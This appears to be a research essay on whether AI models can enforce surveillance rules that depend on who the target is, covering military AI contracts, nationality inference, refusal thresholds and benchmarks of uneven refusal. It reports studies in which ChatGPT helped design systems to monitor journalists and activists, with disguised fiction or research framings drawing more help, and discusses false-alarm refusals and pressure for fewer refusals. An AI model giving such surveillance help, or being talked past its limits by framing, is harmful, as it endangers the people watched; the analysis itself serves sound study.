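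Google's April agreement is weaker. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. The government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings, and Google can't see what users ask on the classified networks.

But OpenAI's layers are less independent than they sound. A guard model has to enforce a written version of the red line, so if lawyers disagree about whether searching bought location data is surveillance, whoever writes the guard's policy has to pick an answer. The guard may also get no more information than the main model, in which case both lack any fact left out of the request. OpenAI's staff could ask the analyst who the target is, but the company's announcement contains no figures for how many requests they review or how often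 the classifiers make mistakes.

It is also unclear what happens when the safety stack blocks something lawful. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the stack. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Altman told employees that he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that the Pentagon tolerates the stack and could stop doing so if a competitor offered a model without one.

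### What the lawyers say

Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may nullify the whole prohibition. Whether a use breaks the clause could depend on how the Department describes it, regardless of how it affects the people in the data. The incidental collection that Section 702 allows is a precedent for this worry. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the government doesn't count this collection as domestic surveillance because Americans aren't the targets.

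Carson raises a separate problem with the word "surveillance". The clause cites FISA, so the Department's lawyers could argue that the word has FISA's meaning, which doesn't include analyzing commercial data.

That argument has a weakness, because the second sentence mentions commercial data by name, and forbidding surveillance through commercial data would be pointless if using such data could never be surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI, thought the new language on surveillance seemed a significant improvement over the old. But Carson notes that the sentence only sets out what "the Department understands", and a government lawyer could argue that this is weaker than a plain prohibition. OpenAI might well win in court, but a model needs a definition beforehand because it has to respond to the analyst within seconds.

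### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit suggested that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

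OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. They may be right, but the records are confusing. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then took that back hours later. Days later, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

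The February 27 agreement still has a section on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text of that section and of another headed "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how often the military's model is supposed to refuse, or who oversees it.

The Pentagon has an understandable reason to want fewer refusals. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would call that a malfunction. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none.

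A low refusal rate doesn't have to conflict with the surveillance clause. If 10 of 10,000 requests to track someone are aimed at Americans, a model that refuses only those 10 has a refusal rate of 0.1%, which is surely minimal. But if it also refuses 1% of the other 9,990 by mistake, it refuses about 110 requests, and roughly 100 of those are false alarms. Almost every refusal then looks like a fault to the people using the model, so they will ask OpenAI for fewer. If OpenAI responds by making the model less cautious about all requests, some of the 10 correct refusals may disappear too, and the overall refusal rate won't show it.

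### Does a model notice surveillance at all?

A model can't protect Americans from surveillance if it doesn't recognize surveillance, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, wrote 55 plainly worded requests and entered each one in a new, logged-out session of the public version of ChatGPT. It gave substantive help with 33. For example, it described how to hide a network of microphones in an apartment, and it designed a system that monitors journalists and activists and recommends what to do about each of them. They also tried 55 different requests disguised as fiction, official research and the like, and ChatGPT helped with 40.

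ChatGPT helped with only 4 of the 11 plain requests about disinformation and censorship. It helped with 29 of the other 44 plain requests, or about two thirds. It helped with all 4 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, and with 6 of the 7 about equipment such as camera networks.

Hussain and Vincent chose their prompts to show a range of possible outputs and stress that the prompts aren't a representative sample, so these numbers don't measure the share of all surveillance requests that ChatGPT would help with. One person scored the answers, although two language models usually agreed with the scores. The study also didn't vary the target's nationality, so it can't show whether ChatGPT treats Americans differently from anyone else. The military's models and guards may behave differently from those on a free website. A model that helps may also have recognized the surveillance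 and treated it as acceptable, since many camera networks are legal.

Even so, 33 out of 55 is a bad sign for the first step in applying a target-dependent rule. One of the requests also shows a problem that better recognition of the target wouldn't solve. It was for a program that takes a list of phone numbers, finds the name and carrier behind each, and checks whether the number has appeared in a data breach, and ChatGPT wrote it. A request like this contains no target, because the user adds the numbers later and can run the program without the model. To enforce the rule, a developer would have to build a check of each person's status into the program or have the model refuse to write it. Refusing would also stop people from using the program on foreigners.

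### Why protect only Americans?

Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, objects that even Anthropic's red line covers only surveillance within the United States. The US Constitution does little to restrain spying on foreigners abroad, and Irion, who teaches information law in Amsterdam, sees no international agreement that would protect them.

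The usual reply is that foreign intelligence is lawful and necessary. Amodei supports using AI for it and argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocratic adversaries. A government that couldn't find out what foreign armies and terrorist groups were planning would fail its citizens, and it can't ask those groups for consent.

This is convincing for the foreign official, whom an agency has a specific reason to watch, but much less so for whole populations. Under a program called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Most of those callers can't have been of any intelligence interest. Someone could consistently accept surveillance of individual foreigners and reject mass surveillance of anyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* takes roughly that position, since its ban on mass surveillance doesn't mention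 nationality, but the red line in the Pentagon agreement covers only domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

Irion wants binding international rules and thinks that, until they exist, the EU should insist that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans' data. If developers tried to meet that demand by adding EU citizens to the list of protected targets, a model would have some 450 million more people to protect and 27 more nationalities to recognize.

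## How well can a model tell who the target is?

It is hard for a model given only a request to recognize even one nationality. Language models are good at guessing where someone lives or where their family comes from, but the analyst's rule depends on citizenship and immigration status. People seldom mention these in their messages because the people they write to already know.

### What the evidence can show

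Most requests contain some mixture of these clues:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "foreign national" | What the user believes, or wants the model to believe | Whether it is true, who checked it and when |
| A name | The family's likely language or region | Citizenship, residence and immigration status |
| The language someone writes in | Where they may have grown up or settled | Citizenship |
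| Places, prices and events they mention | Where they live or have recently been | Citizenship, and whether they are still there |
| Phone numbers and network addresses | The country that issued the number or hosts the connection | Who is using it, and from where |
| Passports, immigration files and company registers | Citizenship, residence or place of incorporation on a certain date | Other citizenships, and anything that changed later |

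The reliability of a user's label for a target depends on the research behind it. An analyst who writes "non-U.S. person" after searching three databases knows more than a model can work out from a few emails, so the model should usually accept the label. But another analyst might type the same words out of habit. A developer could make the difference visible by requiring users to give the label's source and date.

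Documents are the best evidence of a target's citizenship. A US passport proves that its holder is American, so a model that sees one can be certain that he is protected. It can almost never be certain that a target isn't protected, because someone with a Lebanese passport may also be a US citizen. A US visa in that passport would be good evidence that he isn't, since Americans don't need visas to enter their own country. But it wouldn't be proof, because children of American parents can be citizens from birth without knowing it or ever applying for a passport.

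Permanent residents can also be hard to identify, because their status continues after the card that proves it expires. A model given a scan of a card marked "expired 2024" could easily misclassify the holder as no longer protected.

When the target is a company, the problem is usually working out which company the request concerns. A parent incorporated in Delaware and its subsidiary incorporated in Singapore might share a brand, website and email domain. Under FISA's definition, only the parent is a U.S. person. Company registers would settle the target's status, but only after someone had established which company employs the person in the emails.

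Groups are harder still, because even if each member is unlikely to be American, the chance that at least one is can be large. Suppose each of the 30 members of an online group has a 2% chance of being American, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is American is then about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). One American doesn't make the group itself a U.S. person, since the law requires "a substantial number". But if the user asks for a profile of every member, the model has to judge all 30 separately, and it will probably know very little about most of them.

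### Guessing nationality from a name

In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 7,534 names in Latin letters and asked it to choose each person's nationality from a list of 99. It got 75.9% right with a plain instruction and 77.6%, its best result, when told to criticize and revise its first answer. The best conventional classifier, trained on about 60,000 names with their nationalities, got 48.1% right.

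Getting three-quarters of the names right is impressive, and a newer model would probably do better. But some of the errors have little to do with skill. The model guessed that Jordan Williams, who is Welsh, was American, but there are surely also Americans called Jordan Williams, and no model can tell them apart by name alone.

The most common errors were between overlapping labels, such as English and British. For a rule that protects Americans, the important errors are the 24 Jamaicans and 22 Australians whom the model took for Americans. These would be false alarms under the analyst's rule. The test contained only about 50 to 80 names of each nationality, so the model made this mistake for between 30% and 48% of the Jamaicans and between 28% and 44% of the Australians.

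The model took Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, for an Indian, and Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, for a Frenchman. In both cases it seems to have inferred nationality from the origin of the name. It would probably take an American named Matharu for an Indian too. Naturalized citizens and the children of immigrants would therefore lose protection under a rule that covers Americans more often than people with names like Smith.

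Inoshita also found that when the model got the nationality wrong, it still chose a country in the right region 43% of the time. (The paper gives this figure as 86.2%, but that includes the names whose nationality the model got right.) Getting the region right doesn't help much with a legal category, because a Canadian and an American are from the same region but only one of them is protected.

When Inoshita asked the model which of 14 regions a name came from, it was right 71.5% of the time. When asked for nationality instead, it gave one in the right region for 86.2% of names. The model may have lacked information about where the paper drew its regional boundaries. Legal categories have odd boundaries too, so a check may work better if it asks a model for someone's nationality and uses ordinary software to determine whether the rule protects that nationality.

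Models can guess ethnicity more accurately, but ethnicity is even less useful for telling who is a U.S. person. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on names from voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where voters had reported their own race. The highest accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method based on surnames and addresses. Only citizens may register to vote in those states, so everyone in the sample should have been a U.S. person, whatever their ethnicity.

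Ethnicity or religion would matter more if a rule protected a minority, and a model's accuracy in identifying them depends heavily on the country. Dasanaike reports 74.0% accuracy for caste in Indian land records and 64.3% for the religious sect of Lebanese voters, an error rate of more than a third.

### Guessing location from text and network addresses

People give away their location and rough age in small details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) examines a short post whose writer complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout" and about paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The post never names a country, but these details point strongly to Qatar. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010, so must be an adult by now.

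None of this indicates citizenship. Most people who live in Qatar are foreigners, so the writer could be a Qatari, an Indian accountant or an engineer from Texas. The post is good evidence of where the writer is, which matters for rules such as Section 702's ban on targeting people inside the United States, but it is of little use for a rule about nationality.

Researchers often test this ability on Reddit comments. For example, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has the model play an expert investigator, read one author's comments and list its three best guesses about an attribute. Three guesses are enough for a stalker, who can follow up each one, but they are less useful for applying a rule, because a model that guesses "Canada, United States, United Kingdom" still hasn't decided whether to refuse. Counting all three guesses can also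 make a model look considerably more accurate. In Inoshita's test, the right nationality was among the model's top three guesses 87.0% of the time, about nine percentage points more often than it was the top guess.

Network addresses can also be poor evidence. *WebGeoInfer* (2025) tested several ways of locating devices that expose information on the internet. Looking up who had registered a device's address gave the right country 51.95% of the time and the right city 3.69% of the time. An organization can register a large block of addresses at its head office and use them anywhere. The test didn't include people's own phones and laptops, for which the figures may differ.

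A virtual private network (VPN) is designed to hide a person's location by routing their traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites receive the server's address. If the student in Chicago chooses a server in Zurich, he appears to be in Switzerland, and a model that accepts this will treat him as someone abroad. If the foreign official uses a server in Virginia, he appears to be protected. When an address belongs to a VPN company, the model should treat the person's location as unknown. Phone numbers can also mislead, since the +1 prefix covers Canada and Jamaica as well as the United States, and people keep their numbers when they travel.

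### The school in Minab

All of these clues can also go out of date, and in at least one case the result was catastrophic. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher.

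Outdated target data played a central part. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency classified the building as military because it had once belonged to the naval base next door. But according to Just Security, satellite images show that by 2016 the building was separate from the base and had its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds.

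An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note was in a system with no link to the main database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

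AI's role is less clear. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that is more measured than this headline. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

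The AI was mainly the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, which reduced hours of checking to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the site, and it didn't. This appears to conflict with CNN's account that the targeting platform did contain warnings, though the two reports may describe different systems or kinds of alert. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

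*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the strike on the analysts who compile target lists before a war. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

Maven uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says the school was on an AI-generated target list but that AI's role in the strike is unclear. None of these three sources reports that a language model judged the school to be a military building. O'Connor says the Pentagon's findings were still secret in late November.

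Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The argument is plausible for a system that checks such sources. But a model given only the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry would have seen the building listed as military, so even if it carefully followed a rule against attacking schools, it would have had no reason to apply that rule.

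A developer could reduce this risk by attaching a date to every label and having the model give older labels less weight. How quickly that weight should fall depends on the attribute. Someone's place of birth never changes, and citizenship rarely does. A building's use can change within a year or two, and a traveler's location can change overnight.

### Guessing a user's age

Consumer chatbots already infer a protected status on a large scale. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account probably belongs to someone under 18, so that the company can apply extra safeguards for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that starts to look underage is moved to the teen version, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

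ChatGPT's age-detection system sometimes classifies adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who had ended up in teen mode and didn't want to hand over personal information to get out of it. Complaints like these don't give an error rate, because they don't show how many adults the system classified correctly or how many minors it classified as adults. To measure both kinds of error, OpenAI would have to test the system on people whose ages were known from another source.

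OpenAI has been fairly open that it would rather mistake an adult for a minor than a minor for an adult. When it announced that some users might have to show ID, it called this a "privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported. The NSA makes the opposite choice when it presumes that people abroad are foreign, because it risks denying protection to Americans who are entitled to it.

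Age prediction is also easier than identifying the target of surveillance, because the person whose status is in doubt is the user, who wants the mistake corrected and can show a driver's license. The foreign official doesn't know that anyone is asking about him, and the agency can't ask for his passport without alerting him.

### What 95% accuracy means for a million people

Suppose an agency has one record for each of 1,000,000 people, 2% of whom are protected. A model correctly classifies 95% of the protected people and 95% of everyone else.

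Of one million people, 20,000 are protected. The model misses 5% of them, or 1,000, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000, or 49,000. Altogether it flags 68,000 people as protected, but only 19,000 of them (28%) are.

Nearly three in four of the model's flags are mistaken, even though the model hasn't become less accurate. Unprotected people are so much more common that the small share of them it wrongly flags outnumbers all the protected people. An analyst who uses this system may well start to ignore its flags.

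The result changes completely if the records come from an American bank and 90% of the people in them are protected:

| | 2% protected | 90% protected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people | 20,000 | 900,000 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| False alarms | 49,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are protected | 28% | 99% |
| Share of cleared people who are protected | 0.1% | 32% |

The model's flags are almost always right in the bank's records, but nearly a third of the people it clears for tracking are protected. A developer who tested the model on foreign data and then sold it for use on domestic data would see 95% accuracy on both.

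Overall accuracy is an especially bad guide when protected people are rare. In the first set of records, a program that treats everybody as unprotected would be 98% accurate, compared with 95% for the model, but it would miss all 20,000 protected people. A useful evaluation has to report misses and false alarms separately, along with the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the target is protected.

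Independent evidence can make a weak flag more reliable. If a second check is also right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the model's, then 88% of the people they both flag will be protected. For example, the second check might use immigration files while the model reads messages. If the second check is another language model reading the same messages, its agreement is much weaker evidence.

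### Ten decisions about one person

A model may have to decide many times whether the same person is protected, as the agency searches his messages, summarizes them and adds him to a chart of contacts. If the model recognizes a protected person 95% of the time and makes ten independent decisions about him, the chance of at least one miss is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). One miss can be enough to produce the report that the rule forbids.

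In practice, a model's errors about the same person are correlated. The model gets the teacher from Ohio wrong because she lives in Lyon and writes in French, and both will still be true the next time someone asks. In the extreme case, where the model always repeats its first answer, it misses 5% of protected people all ten times and never misses the rest. The average number of misses is the same as if the errors were independent, but they all fall on that 5%.

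Inoshita's results suggest that errors about nationality are close to this extreme. In one method, the model guessed five times for each name and the most common answer won. If the guesses had been independent and each had a 75.9% chance of being right, at least three of the five would have been right for about 91% of names. The vote was right for only 76.3%, hardly better than a single guess, because a model that misreads a name tends to misread it every time.

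Asking the same model again, or asking it to double-check without new information, is therefore a poor safeguard, because it mostly reproduces the first answer. Records make this worse, because once someone enters "foreign" in a database, later users and models will treat the entry as evidence. The entry for the school in Minab similarly stayed in place for a decade after the facts had changed.

### How sure is sure enough?

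What a model should do with an uncertain case depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Someone has to decide that, because the model's accuracy doesn't determine it.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is protected, given everything the model has seen. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss, and C_false alarm the cost of a false alarm. If the model goes ahead, it does harm only when the target is protected, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. It should refuse when refusing costs less:

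(1 − *p*) × C_false alarm < *p* × C_miss

Adding *p* × C_false alarm to both sides gives C_false alarm < *p* × (C_false alarm + C_miss), so the rule is:

protect the target when *p* > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. The model should then protect anyone at least that likely to be American, even though most of those people will turn out to be foreign.

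In the example of a million records, a flagged person has a 28% chance of being protected. That is well above the 4.8% threshold, so the model should refuse to track any of the 68,000 flagged people, even though 49,000 of those refusals will be mistakes. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 33%, and the model should ignore its flags. The 19,000 people it had correctly flagged would then lose their protection, even though the model could recognize them just as well as before.

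The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model estimates a 2% chance of being American for each person in a group that is 10% American, it will go ahead in cases where it should refuse. Developers can check this by collecting cases in which the model gave the same probability and counting how many targets were protected. They would need to repeat the check for different groups, because a model could be accurate on average and still be far too confident that people with foreign names aren't American.

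Even a model that reads messages perfectly needs a threshold. The two neighbors in Chicago called Adeyemi could write messages that are alike in every relevant way, though one is a permanent resident and the other has a student visa. A model that sees only the messages has to treat them the same. If it protects both, it raises a false alarm about the student, and if it protects neither, it misses the permanent resident. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people who write such messages are U.S. persons. A perfect reader would put the probability that any one of them is a U.S. person at 40%, and would still have to choose between 60 false alarms and 40 misses.

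When the text leaves the target's status open, even a model that follows its rule perfectly needs a threshold for how likely it must be that the rule covers the target. A rule such as "do not track U.S. persons" doesn't specify one. If the developer doesn't choose the threshold explicitly, it will emerge from training, perhaps as a side effect of an attempt to reduce refusals in general.

The ratio should also depend on the action. If the model wrongly declines to sort a foreigner's card payments, an analyst loses an hour, and if it wrongly agrees to sort an American's, the American loses some privacy. For a missile strike, someone might reasonably think a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The model would then refuse if the chance that the target is protected were above about 0.1%. It would need 99.9% confidence that a building isn't a school, which a ten-year-old database entry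 could hardly justify.

### Asking first

Besides going ahead or refusing, a model can ask the user for more information or pass the case to a person with access to better records.

Suppose asking always produces the right answer and is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, while a miss is still 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Asking is then better than going ahead whenever *p* is above 1%, and better than refusing whenever *p* is below 80%, so the model should ask about everyone in between. That includes all the people it flags in the first set of records. On these assumptions, reviewing the flags would roughly halve the total harm from errors and reviews, compared with refusing every time.

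Reviewing 68,000 flags at five minutes each would take nearly 5,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three people. An agency might accept this for a database that it will use for a decade, but it would be far too slow for an analyst who wants an answer this afternoon. Reviewing flags also wouldn't find the 1,000 protected people whom the model never flagged.

The user's answers won't always be right either, because the user may not know the target's citizenship or may lie about it. Even FBI staff mislabeled some of the terms they searched for. Asking "What evidence do you have of this person's citizenship, and how old is it?" will probably get a more useful answer than "Is this person American?", because the user has to look something up.

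The model also has to notice when it should question who the target is. Albergotti describes a review, normally held 24 to 48 hours before a strike on a fixed target, in which people look over the site and send anything odd to software that compares satellite images. Reviewers of the Minab site would have had little reason to find it odd without an older image to compare with the new one. Making some checks automatic would be safer, for example whenever the action is irreversible and the evidence is more than a year old.

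People skip such checks because they take time. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A ten-minute search for newer information about each one would have taken about 170 hours of staff time, or a day's work for about 20 people.

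## How do current models respond when only the target changes?

If a request states who the target is, the model doesn't have to guess. The analyst might write "compile the movements of Ms. Adeyemi, a US citizen", then send the same request about "Ms. Adeyemi, a Nigerian citizen". Two requests that differ only in who the target is form a counterfactual pair.

Researchers have mostly used counterfactual pairs to look for bias. They give the model no rule about nationality, religion or gender, and check whether its answers differ anyway. These unintended differences also matter for target-dependent constraints, because a developer who adds a rule protecting Americans may be adding it to a model that already treats Americans and foreigners differently.

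### Reading a pair of answers

The same two answers can be right or wrong depending on whether the model has a rule to follow:

| Request about the American | Request about the foreigner | With no rule | With a rule protecting Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Consistent | False alarm |
| Helps | Helps | Consistent | Miss |
| Refuses | Helps | Unintended difference | Correct |
| Helps | Refuses | Unintended difference | Miss and false alarm |

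Treating both targets alike is usually right when there is no rule, and always a mistake when there is one.

Average refusal rates can hide differences within pairs. Suppose a model gets 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the target's nationality, and it refuses 200 of the requests about Americans and 200 of those about foreigners. The rates are equal, but the model might have refused only the request about an American in 60 pairs and only the one about a foreigner in another 60. Nationality would then have changed the outcome in 12% of pairs.

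Some of those changes would be noise, because any rewording can alter the answer in a borderline case. A careful test therefore includes swaps that shouldn't affect the answer, to measure how much answers vary anyway.

Changing only one feature of a request is also hard. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) used a language model to rewrite requests for help with misconduct, changing one feature at a time, such as the user's motivation. Of 160 rewrites, only 116 changed the intended feature and left the other important ones alone. Across eight models, refusal changed most when a request to do something became a question about whether doing it was acceptable. The study didn't vary the target, but it suggests that tests based on a few hand-written pairs of requests could end up measuring differences in phrasing rather than the effect of the target.

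### What PowerBench tested

PowerBench, from October 2026, is the most useful recent test for a rule about nationality, because it varies the target's country across hundreds of requests and 24 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Martorell and colleagues wrote 192 requests of each of four kinds:

- the user gains power without taking it from anyone;
- the target loses power and the user gains nothing;
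- the user takes power from the target;
- nobody's power changes, but a cautious model might still decline (the control).

In one request to take power, someone with a new doctorate asks how to get appointed to a post that would decide the terms of a national research archive. All the archive's registered contributors now vote on those terms, and they would lose that vote. The contributors' nationality varies between versions of the request.

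The countries came from three pools of 21: those close to the United States, those close to China, and those about equally distant from both. The researchers sorted them using votes at the United Nations, military ties, trade and records of conflict. They then ran each request with 18 combinations of user and target country, which made 13,824 requests per model and about 332,000 responses across all models. The paper's total of 495,936 responses also includes tests of eight languages and of AI agents as users.

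The models had no rule to follow. The prompt only told them to be a helpful assistant and stated the user's country. The researchers also switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. PowerBench therefore measures something like a model's first reaction to a stated nationality.

### What swapping the countries did

Swapping the user's and target's sides had little effect on average refusal rates. The researchers compared requests in which a user on the US side targeted someone on the China side with the same requests the other way round. For each of the four kinds of request, the two refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. When both countries were neutral, the largest difference was 0.5 points.

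The odds ratios show the pattern more clearly. The odds of refusal are the chance that a model refuses divided by the chance that it helps. A ratio below 1 in the middle column means the models refused less when the target was on the US side.

| Kind of request | Target on the US side, compared with the China side | Two neutral countries |
|---|---|---|
| User gains, nobody loses | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Target loses, user gains nothing | 0.83 | 0.99 |
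| User takes power from the target | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Nobody's power changes | 1.07 | 0.95 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the 0.83 is clearly distinguishable from chance. The 0.88 is borderline, although the equivalent figure was significant when the researchers gave the most-used models more weight. They detected no difference for neutral countries or for requests that shift no power.

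The models were slightly more willing to help someone weaken a target on the US side than one on the China side. This held for both the 12 American and the 12 Chinese models, which is some evidence against the theory that models favor the country that built them. The difference wasn't significant among requests that set the United States directly against China, so the evidence is weaker for the two countries themselves.

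The small average differences also hid many individual changes. Each kind of request had 384 pairs (192 requests, each with two sets of countries). Swapping the countries changed the average model's answer in 51 pairs when the target would lose power and the user would gain nothing, and in 57 when the user would take that power. A difference of 1.7 points amounts to 6 or 7 pairs, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. Some were surely noise, but individual models favored one side more consistently than chance would explain, except when both countries were neutral.

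### The target's country on its own

Nationality affected refusal even in the control requests, which shift no power. When Martorell and colleagues estimated the effects of the user's country and the target's country separately, the odds of refusal were 1.37 times as high for a Chinese user as for an American user, and also 1.37 times as high for a Chinese target as for an American target. Each comparison swapped the two countries at the same time, so one effect raised refusal and the other lowered it by about the same amount. The combined result can therefore look as if nationality made no difference.

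The separate estimate for the target is the relevant one for the analyst's rule, because the analyst stays the same and only the target changes. The odds of refusal were higher for Chinese targets than for American ones in all four kinds of request. The odds ratio reached 1.78 when the target would lose power and the user would gain nothing.

If a model has a 20% chance of refusing a borderline request about an American, an odds ratio of 1.37 raises that to about 26% for a Chinese target, and 1.78 raises it to about 31%. The effect on average refusal rates is smaller, because the models refuse or accept many requests regardless of the target.

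In requests where the target would lose power, models protected American targets the least of the five groups of countries. A developer who adds a rule protecting Americans may therefore be starting with a model that tends to protect them slightly less than other targets.

How far this applies to surveillance is uncertain. In one of the eight types of control request, the user wants legal ways to find or learn more about a particular person or group, which is close to what the analyst wants. But the ratio of 1.37 covers all eight types together, including dark fiction and one-sided political arguments.

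### Larger effects than nationality

Naming any nationality seems to have mattered more than which one was named. The refusal rate for requests to take power from the target rose from 23.6% when the request named no country to 31.6% when it did. In the control, the refusal rate rose from 20.3% to 24.7%. The versions with nationalities also included the user's country in the background information, so the targets' labels may not explain the whole increase.

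This could complicate a rule about U.S. persons, because the obvious way to help a model apply one is to label every target's nationality. If the labels themselves make the model more cautious, it will refuse more requests about both Americans and foreigners, so labels meant to prevent misses will add false alarms.

The number of people affected mattered even more. The models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. The requests described different situations, so they weren't counterfactual pairs, but this gap is far larger than any gap between nationalities.

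Refusal rates also varied widely between models. When the requests named no country, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 1.3% of them on average, and xAI's Grok 4.3 refused 35.2%. Switching between these two models would change an agency's refusal rate much more than changing the nationality of its targets would.

Turning on reasoning might also change these results. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning lowered refusal on average, but the researchers haven't measured its effect on the differences between nationalities. The requests were also single messages that involved no harmful or illegal means. Countries close to China are on average poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those close to the United States, and some of the models' extra caution may be a reaction to those facts. Such caution isn't necessarily bias, since a lawyer would also hesitate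 longer over a request involving a country under sanctions.

### Hateful requests and older models

Earlier research found that models refused unevenly across targets, even when they should decline the request whoever the target is. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 templates for hateful text, such as a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve education or healthcare. They inserted each of 41 groups into each template and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B).

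| | Most refused | Least refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

There were exceptions. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders, and the sexual orientation that models protected most varied by model. The models refused most of the time whoever the target was. In a sample of 500 hand-labeled answers, 86% were refusals.

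Khorramrouz and Levy didn't investigate the cause. A plausible guess is that developers trained these models on many examples of hatred toward groups that often face it, but few of hatred toward Taoists or Canadians. The models would then have learned something like a target-dependent rule that nobody wrote down.

Newer work suggests that the problem persists in later models. PowerBench, which tested 2026 models with very different requests, also found American targets among the least protected. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, to say something good, bad or "toxic" about each of 240 social groups, and collected more than 1.4 million texts. Refusals varied with the group, the wording and the character the researchers told the model to imitate.

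The best evidence on national security requests comes from Lee and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Martorell and colleagues. Models produced more harmful output when a request involved American organizations than when it involved Korean ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to attacks that their inventors had refined on US-centered models. If so, the difference reflects how well the attacks worked as well as how protective the models were of each country.

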